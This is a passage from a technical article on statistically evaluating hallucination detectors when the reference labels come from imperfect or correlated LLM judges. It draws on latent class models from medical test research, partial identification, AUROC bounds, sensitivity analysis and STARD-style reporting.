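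These estimates fit the votes exactly. Under conditional independence, the judges' true error rates would produce about 216 split votes, but the data contain none. A larger test set would therefore only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong estimates.

The model estimates the shrinkage factor as 1, so it also leaves AUROC uncorrected. If the 80 answers are all long, each judge is identical to the labeler in the earlier length example, and a detector that only measures length keeps its AUROC of 0.60.

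Disagreement among the judges doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose each judge independently rejects each of the 280 answers that look wrong with probability 0.90 and accepts each of the other 720 with probability 0.95. The model estimates a prevalence of 28%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true specificity is 0.865, and each judge's PPV is 0.625 instead of the estimated 0.875. The votes satisfy the independence assumption, so the model would fit even with a hundred such judges, but its latent class consists of answers that look wrong to them, some of which are correct.

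Adding a better judge doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a flawless fourth judge joins the three unanimous ones. It accepts the 80 correct answers that they reject, so the model estimates that it misses 29% of the wrong answers.

Weaker correlations can have a similar effect. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that a general positive correlation among tests would make the model overestimate sensitivity and specificity.

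### Experience in medicine

Medical researchers often relax the independence assumption by adding a random effect, an unobserved quantity for each patient that makes several tests more or less likely to be positive together. Asselineau and colleagues compared three models of their five campylobacter tests: one with no dependence, one with a random effect shared by all five, and one with a random effect shared only by the three immune-based tests. Models with a shared effect require at least four tests.

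Five tests have 32 possible result patterns, but only 17 occurred among the 623 patients, and only ten occurred at least three times. All five tests were positive in 41 patients. The independence model predicted 34.2 such patients, and the two dependence models predicted 42.4 and 40.2. Overall goodness-of-fit tests rejected the independence model and the first dependence model but not the second, although its p-values were barely above the 5% threshold. Pairwise checks still found unexplained dependence within two pairs of tests.

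The researchers chose the third model because it fitted best and made biological sense. They warn in an abstract on the same data that different dependence structures can lead to inconsistent accuracy estimates (collected in Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*).

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, show how large the differences can be. They reanalyzed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 patients with fever in Thailand. The patients had a culture and four blood tests for antibodies, including IHA and ELISA. In their models, the researchers assumed that culture never gives false positives.

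| Dependence among the blood tests | Culture sensitivity (95% interval) | IHA specificity | ELISA specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% (53–69) | 87% | 97% |
| Among the infected | 60% (52–69) | 84% | 97% |
| Among the uninfected | 74% (59–97) | 75% | 88% |
| Among both | 67% (57–79) | 76% | 95% |

The last model predicted the data best, but the second and third were close behind. Those two fit almost equally well, yet their estimates of culture's sensitivity differ by 14 percentage points.

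In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, wrongly assuming that all tests were independent most distorted the estimates for the one test that was. Four blood tests had correlated errors among the infected, while a culture-like test with a specificity of 0.99 had independent errors. Under the independence model, the 95% interval for culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations, compared with 96.9% under the correct model. When culture detects an infection that the four blood tests miss, the independence model tends to treat the result as a false positive. Treating culture as perfect gave worse results overall than assuming independence.

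Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among the infected, even when it is uncertain, because doing so loses little precision. But Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the extra terms can leave more unknowns than the data can determine. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, researchers should ideally specify the dependence in advance, from knowledge of how the tests work.

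Albert and Dodd studied whether the data can identify the right dependence structure. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on schistosomiasis tests, summarizes their work and related simulations. It reports that estimates of accuracy and prevalence differed substantially between models, and that two forms of dependence were usually very hard to distinguish statistically with ten or fewer tests. Asselineau and colleagues did find differences in fit with five tests, but better fit does not prove that a model's estimated error rates are correct.

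They also cite Pepe and Janes for the more basic concern that clinicians may not know what the classes represent. A class may correspond to a related condition instead of the disease itself. Asselineau and colleagues consider the method most meaningful for infections, where the bacterium is either present or absent and the tests detect it directly. Whether an answer is wrong is usually less clear-cut, particularly if the answer is vague or only partly right.

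### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Zhang and Martinez adapted the latent class model to repeated verdicts from one judge. They used seven judges with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge graded 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three prompts, one of which omitted the reference answer. They used human labels to determine the true error rates for 42 combinations of judge, prompt and half of the benchmark.

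The standard model assumes that the ten verdicts are independent. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts missed the true value. It also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in every setting, by a median of 0.310. These errors occur because the judge usually repeats the same verdict, and the model counts that repetition as evidence of accuracy.

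Zhang and Martinez instead give each answer its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean depends on whether the answer is right or wrong. One additional parameter, $\rho$, measures how strongly the verdicts on the same answer are correlated. With $N$ verdicts, the number of independent verdicts they are worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent verdicts cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho$ = 0.8, ten verdicts are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and no number of verdicts can be equivalent to more than 1.25. Estimating $\rho$ raises the minimum number of verdicts per answer from three to five, and five are still too few for some sets of error rates.

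On the balanced half of the benchmark, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time for both the prevalence and the share of wrong answers accepted. But the intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted were 0.53 wide on average, so they give little information about the judge. In simulations with $\rho$ = 0.90 and ten verdicts, the method still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by 0.19. Many of the measured correlations were close to 0.90.

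The model worked best with judges that were already accurate. When sensitivity and specificity added up to more than 1.8, the model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.963. When they added up to less than 1.2, the AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than guessing.

If $\rho$ equals 1, every rerun gives the same verdict and no number of reruns can identify the error rates. An evaluator who applied a model that allows for this possibility to the unanimous votes in the blind-spot example could not tell whether the judges are perfect. That result is more accurate than the standard model's conclusion, but it still provides no estimate of the judges' errors.

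### Dependence between different judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between different judges with an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For answers with true status $d$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(d)}y_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(d)}y_jy_k\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ describes judge $j$'s own tendency to vote 1, and a positive $W_{jk}$ makes judges $j$ and $k$ more likely to vote 1 together. One version uses the same $W$ for both classes, and a more flexible version uses a separate $W$ for each class.

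In a constructed example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree and judge 2 usually differs from them, but on one answer judges 2 and 3 vote for class 1 and judge 1 votes against it. The correct probability of class 1 given these votes is 0.038. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives 0.968, because it doesn't account for this combination of votes being far rarer in class 1 than in class 0.

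The researchers tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
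| Ising, same dependence in both classes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising, separate dependence for each class | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

These are useful gains from the same votes, but they required between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled examples, and even the best method mislabeled about a third of the summaries. With six judges, the most flexible version of the model has 43 unknowns, compared with 13 for the version that assumes independence. The model also describes dependence only between pairs of judges. The experiments measured the accuracy of the labels but did not test whether the estimated error rates were correct.

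### Ranking models without knowing the judge's errors

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions are possible without estimating the judge's error rates. It ranks answering models rather than detectors. When the judge labels each answer right or wrong, a model's share of "wrong" labels falls between the share of right answers the judge rejects and the share of wrong answers it rejects. If these two rates are the same for every model and the judge is better than guessing, ranking the models from the smallest share of "wrong" labels to the largest gives their true order from most to least accurate.

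Vossler and colleagues prove that two judges and four answering models are enough to recover the ranking when a judge may treat its own answers differently. With three or more score levels, the true ranking can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data, because different judge error rates can produce the same scores.

Vossler and colleagues vary their assumptions to see whether the ranking of models changes. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, scored 19 models on three of the five benchmarks. As the judges' error rates were allowed to differ more between models, the ranking's correlation with the original stayed above 0.95 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. Their 95% intervals for a model's rank on GPQA contained the true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that accounted only for sampling error.

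Ranking models simply by their share of "wrong" labels fails in Fiedler's biology example, where the judge did not treat both models alike.

### What checks can find and what expert labels add

With three labelers, a latent class model has as many unknowns as there are free vote-pattern frequencies, so it usually fits perfectly whether or not independence holds. With four or more, the evaluator can compare the predicted and observed number of answers for each vote pattern and look for pairs of labelers that agree more than the model predicts. Many patterns will be rare, which makes standard chi-squared p-values unreliable. For the campylobacter data, tests meant to reject a correct model 5% of the time did so between 0.2% and 11.6% of the time. Asselineau and colleagues instead simulated 500 datasets from the fitted model to find how large a discrepancy could arise by chance.

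They also started the fitting from 100 different sets of values, since the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best. They then refitted the model with each immune-based test left out in turn. An evaluator with several judges from one family can do the same with those judges. If the estimates change a lot when one judge is removed, that suggests the model depends on the family's shared errors. However, stable estimates do not rule out an error that all the judges share. In the blind-spot example, if any one of the three judges were removed, the other two would still mark the same 280 answers wrong.

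Expert labels can reveal such an error because they fix an answer's true status in the model, instead of adding another vote that the other judges can outweigh. If an expert checks 20 random answers from the 280 that the judges unanimously marked wrong, about six should turn out to be right. The chance of finding none is about one in a thousand. If the expert confirms that 14 of the 20 are wrong, the estimated PPV is 0.70 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.85). The interval is wide, but it excludes the model's estimate of 1.

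Zhang and Martinez found a similar benefit when they revealed the true labels of 10% of the answers. In the settings where the judge was better than guessing, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 0.122 to 0.027. They chose the samples to have nearly the same share of wrong answers as the full set, so a random sample of that size would help less. The labels did not help the model identify which of the other answers were wrong, because a label on one answer adds little information about another whose votes are ambiguous.

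Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference over a latent class model when the evaluator has a random sample of expert labels and needs only an overall rate, because prediction-powered inference makes weaker assumptions about the judge's errors. For the same reason, Zou and colleagues' version of prediction-powered inference is preferable for AUROC. When such a sample is available, a latent class model is more useful for choosing judges and weighting their votes than for correcting the detector's result.

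## Comparing and reporting detectors when label error remains

An evaluator often can't learn the labeler's exact error rates, or whether its errors are related to the detector's scores. The labels can still narrow AUROC to a range. Suppose a detector gives ten answers scores from 10 down to 1, and the labeler marks the answers at 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5 wrong. Pairing each answer marked wrong with each answer marked right gives 25 pairs, and the detector scores the one marked wrong higher in 23 of them. The two exceptions pair the answer at 7, which is marked right, with the answers at 6 and 5. AUROC measured against these labels is therefore 0.92.

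Now suppose that one of the ten labels may be mistaken, and nobody knows which.

| Mistaken label | True AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| The answer at 7 is wrong | 1.00 |
| The answer at 5 is right | 0.96 |
| The answer at 4 is wrong | 0.88 |
| The answer at 10 is right | 0.75 |
| The answer at 1 is wrong | 0.75 |

The other possible mistakes give values in between, so the true AUROC lies between 0.75 and 1.00. The largest shift, 0.17, is close to the worst-case limit of 0.20 from Amit and colleagues. That limit is no smaller for weak detectors, because even a mediocre detector may give its top score to an answer marked wrong. If that label is mistaken, the detector loses credit for every pair it ranked correctly with that answer.

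Ranges for single detectors can make a comparison look more doubtful than it is. Suppose a second detector orders the ten answers the same way, except that it puts the answer at 4 above the answer at 5. Its AUROC is 0.88, and with one possible mistake its range is 0.71 to 0.96, which overlaps most of the first detector's range. But a single mistake cannot put the second detector ahead, because the two detectors order only one pair differently. If one label in that pair is wrong, the detectors tie, and both labels must be wrong to reverse the ranking. An evaluator should therefore change the same labels for both detectors and look at the difference in AUROC, instead of comparing one detector's worst case with the other's best.

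### Bounds when the number of errors is known

For larger test sets, nobody has to try every combination of mistakes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, give a formula for a labeler that misses some positives but raises no false alarms. Rank the answers from the lowest score to the highest. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers marked wrong and right, $R_1$ the sum of the ranks of those marked wrong, $k$ the number of wrong answers that the labeler missed, and $S_k$ the sum of their ranks. Then

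$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{R_1+S_k-\tfrac12(n_1+k)(n_1+k+1)}{(n_1+k)(n_0-k)}$$

AUROC reaches its upper limit if the missed answers have the highest scores among those marked right, and its lower limit if they have the lowest scores. In the ten-answer example with one miss, $R_1$ is 38, so the limits are (38 + 7 − 21)/24 = 1.00 and (38 + 1 − 21)/24 = 0.75.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the formula to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The available labels record rearrests, which miss offenses that lead to no arrest. Among white defendants the measured AUROC was about 0.69. If another 5% of them had reoffended without a rearrest, the true AUROC could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and if another 12% had, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

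The labeler in the running example makes both kinds of error. Suppose two detectors, X and Y, each either flag an answer or don't, with these results on its 1,000 labels:

| | Both flag | Only X | Only Y | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 90 | 50 | 24 | 96 | 260 |
| Marked right | 90 | 70 | 70 | 510 | 740 |

X flags 140 of the 260 answers labeled wrong and 160 of the 740 labeled right, so its measured AUROC is 0.66. If the label errors were independent of its flags, its true AUROC would be 0.74. If the evaluator knows only that 80 of the "wrong" labels and 20 of the "right" labels are mistaken, the true AUROC could be as low as 0.50 or as high as 0.81. It is lowest if X flagged all 80 of the answers mislabeled as wrong and none of the 20 mislabeled as right, because X then flags 60 of the 200 answers that are actually wrong and 240 of the 800 that are actually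 right, or 30% of each. It is highest if X flagged none of the 80 and all of the 20. So even an evaluator who knows the labeler's exact error rates can't rule out that X is no better than chance.

*Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018) derives bounds of this kind for the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test when the reference's error rates are known. Of the seven correction methods reviewed by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, only this one gives upper and lower limits instead of a single value. For X, sensitivity lies between 0.30 and 0.80, and specificity between 0.70 and 0.83. The medical paper, motivated by a biomarker for acute kidney injury, likewise found that the bounds are sometimes tight enough to be useful and sometimes quite wide.

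### Judges whose errors may depend on each other in any way

A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes this approach to medical tests. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply it to panels of model judges and allow any dependence between the judges' errors.

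They prove that without further restrictions the votes contain no information about prevalence, however many judges vote and however often. Any pattern of votes could have come from judges who vote the same way on wrong answers as on right ones, and then any share of wrong answers from 0 to 100% fits the data. Assuming that wrong answers tend to get at least as many "wrong" votes as right answers doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many. A larger test set doesn't help either. If a method always returns an interval and is valid at the 95% level under these assumptions, it must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

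Latent class models escape this result only by assuming a particular form of dependence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer instead rely on minimum accuracies established with expert labels. If a judge's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity at least $b$, and it marks a share $m$ of the answers wrong, the prevalence $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max\left\{0,\frac{m+b-1}{b}\right\}\le \pi\le \min\left\{1,\frac{m}{a}\right\}$$

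In the running example, with both minimums at 0.90, prevalence lies between 17.8% and 28.9%. No tighter range is possible for one judge without more information. With several judges, the evaluator computes a range for each and keeps their overlap.

Their test case is 1,000 responses labeled by three older models. Experts found 65% of the responses toxic. GPT-4's measured sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.871 give bounds of 49.7% and 70.7% on the toxic share. Replacing the measured rates with lower confidence limits, to allow for the size of the validation sample, widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and did not narrow the range further. When the researchers kept only the vote counts, not which model cast each vote, the first range grew to 34.8–73.1%. Evaluators should therefore store every judge's verdict separately.

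These bounds are for prevalence, but an extension in the same paper bounds the difference between the two true classes in the average of any recorded quantity. The extension covers the AUROC of a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, because that AUROC depends only on the difference between the detector's flag rates in the two classes.

### How much dependence would reverse a ranking

Worst-case bounds assume that label errors fall where they affect the result most, which is rarely plausible. A sensitivity analysis instead gradually increases the dependence between errors and scores to find when the conclusion changes. Fogliato and colleagues did this for a test of whether COMPAS scores mean the same for black and white defendants. COMPAS passed, but it would have failed if there had been 20 unrecorded reoffenders among the white defendants, all at one particular score level. When the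 researchers assumed that no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any level went unrecorded, 30 were needed to make it fail.

Varying only the labeler's overall error rates isn't enough to compare detectors. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* varies these rates in its evaluation of software that looks for strokes in head scans. It recalculates the software's accuracy for reference sensitivities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and specificities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999. It then draws both rates at random 50,000 times, discards draws that imply a negative number of patients, and reports how many remain. The random draws have a mean sensitivity of 0.92, which is below all three fixed values, so the fixed values alone give too reassuring a picture. Both analyses assume that the reference's errors are unrelated to the software's. Under that assumption, label error cannot reverse a ranking of detectors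 as long as the reference is better than chance.

What can reverse the ranking of X and Y is a labeler whose error rates differ between the answers that only X flags and those that only Y flags. The answers that both flag or neither flags add nothing to the difference between them. Let $W_X$ and $R_X$ be the numbers of truly wrong and truly right answers that only X flags, $W_Y$ and $R_Y$ the same for Y, and $W$ and $R$ the totals in the test set. Then

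$$\text{AUROC}_X-\text{AUROC}_Y=\frac12\left[\frac{W_X-W_Y}{W}-\frac{R_X-R_Y}{R}\right]$$

With the noisy labels, this is ½ × (26/260 − 0/740) = 0.05 in favor of X.

The evaluator can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to the 120 answers that only X flags and the 94 that only Y flags. In the table, the prevalence stays at 20% and the labeler's sensitivity at 0.90. The rate at which the labeler wrongly rejects right answers is fixed at 10% for those that only Y flags and varies for those that only X flags.

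| Right answers flagged only by X that the labeler rejects | True lead of X |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.000 |
| 40% | −0.061 |

The ranking reverses if the labeler is about three times as strict on the right answers that only X flags. That could happen if X tends to flag long answers and the labeler tends to mark long answers wrong. The labeler can't be marking more than 42% of the right answers in this group wrong, since that would imply a negative number of wrong answers in the group. Missed errors can't reverse the ranking by themselves. The labeler would have to miss about 23 of the wrong answers that only Y flags, which is more than half of them, but it misses only 20 wrong answers in the whole test set.

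For continuous scores, the evaluator can use one set of labeler error rates for answers that score above a chosen threshold and another for answers below it. To compare detectors X and Y, the evaluator could instead use one set for answers that X ranks much higher than Y does and another for answers that Y ranks much higher.

### One comparison from start to finish

The comparison of X and Y starts with the uncorrected difference in AUROC, 0.05, and its 95% interval. A bootstrap estimates the interval by drawing 1,000 answers from the test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputing the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each drawn answer must keep its label and both detectors' flags, because the two AUROCs share much of their chance variation. In this example, the large-sample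 formula gives a standard error of 0.018 and an interval of about 0.015 to 0.085, which a bootstrap would closely match. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would raise the standard error to 0.024.

This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling the answers. It would be just as narrow if the labeler were biased toward X, so the next step is to see whether expert labels rule out the 30% false-rejection rate at which the ranking reverses. Suppose experts check 200 random answers, of which only about 24 are flagged by X alone. If 14 of those 24 are correct and the labeler rejected two of the 14, its false-rejection rate on them is 14%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 40%. That interval includes 30%, so the sample is far too small to settle the ranking, although it is large enough to measure the labeler's overall specificity well.

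More random checks would be an expensive way to find out. It is cheaper to have the experts label the rest of the 214 answers on which X and Y differ, about 171 more. This is not discrepant resolution, because the experts check every answer on which the detectors differ, whatever its label. They shouldn't know which detector flagged it. Suppose they find the following:

| | Truly wrong | Truly right | Right answers the labeler rejected |
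|---|---|---|---|
| Only X flags | 48 | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Only Y flags | 18 | 76 | 7 (9%) |

The labeler is about equally strict on both groups. The interval for the 11% is 6% to 20%, which excludes 30%.

The corrected difference also requires the total number of wrong answers. X and Y agree on 786 answers, and the random sample contains 157 of these. If experts found 27 of the 157 wrong, about 135 of the 786 are wrong, and the total number of wrong answers is about 201. X's lead is then ½ × (30/201 + 4/799) = 0.077.

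The bootstrap for this figure has to resample both sources of data. Fiedler resamples the test items and the validation sample separately, and keeps the results of the compared models paired. Here, each round would

- draw 1,000 test answers with replacement, each with both flags and any expert label it has because the detectors differ on it,
- draw 157 answers with replacement from the checked answers on which the detectors agree, and re-estimate the share that is wrong,
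- recompute the corrected difference from both.

The same large-sample approach gives an interval of about 0.03 to 0.12, so X is better on questions like these. Holding the number of wrong answers fixed at 201 would make the interval too narrow, but only slightly, because that number matters little for the difference between the detectors. The effect would be larger for the AUROC of either detector alone.

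The experts may have made mistakes too, but reversing the ranking would take about 25 among their 214 labels, all in X's favor. That is unlikely for careful experts on short factual answers, but not for annotators who are right 77% of the time, as single annotators were on TRIVIA+.

When detectors give continuous scores, every answer can affect the difference between their AUROCs, so checking only the answers on which they disagree isn't enough. The evaluator can compute a corrected AUROC for each detector using the same checked answers, for example with prediction-powered inference, and subtract one from the other in each bootstrap round.

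### What to report

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a standard list for medical journals, sets out 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Many apply directly to evaluations of hallucination detectors. Item 12b covers the reference standard's cut-offs, which here are the labeler's threshold, and whether the researchers chose them in advance. Item 15 covers how they handled unclear results, such as refusals and "cannot judge" verdicts. Item 23 is a table of the new test's results against the reference's, like the one for X and Y above, which would let readers redo the sensitivity analysis.

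No item requires researchers to report the reference standard's error rates. Xie and colleagues propose additions that come closer: researchers should state whether the reference is imperfect, explain how they dealt with its limitations, and discuss or test the effect of a biased prevalence estimate. Fiedler's checklist for model judges, by contrast, requires researchers to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and to state which kinds of randomness each interval covers. If the judge is poor, the checklist recommends weakening the claim instead of picking the most favorable correction.

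For a comparison of hallucination detectors, a short list would be:

| Report | Closest STARD item |
|---|---|
| The labeler, its model version, prompt and threshold, and when the evaluator fixed them | 10b, 11, 12b |
| The share of answers marked wrong and the estimated true share | 23, for the first only |
| The labeler's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, overall and by answer length and answering model | None |
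| Any model that the labeler shares with a detector or with the system that wrote the answers | 13b, in part |
| Uncorrected and corrected results, with paired intervals and a note of what the bootstrap resampled | 14, 24 |
| The range over which the ranking holds, such as "X leads unless the labeler rejects 30% of the right answers that only X flags" | 26, in general terms |
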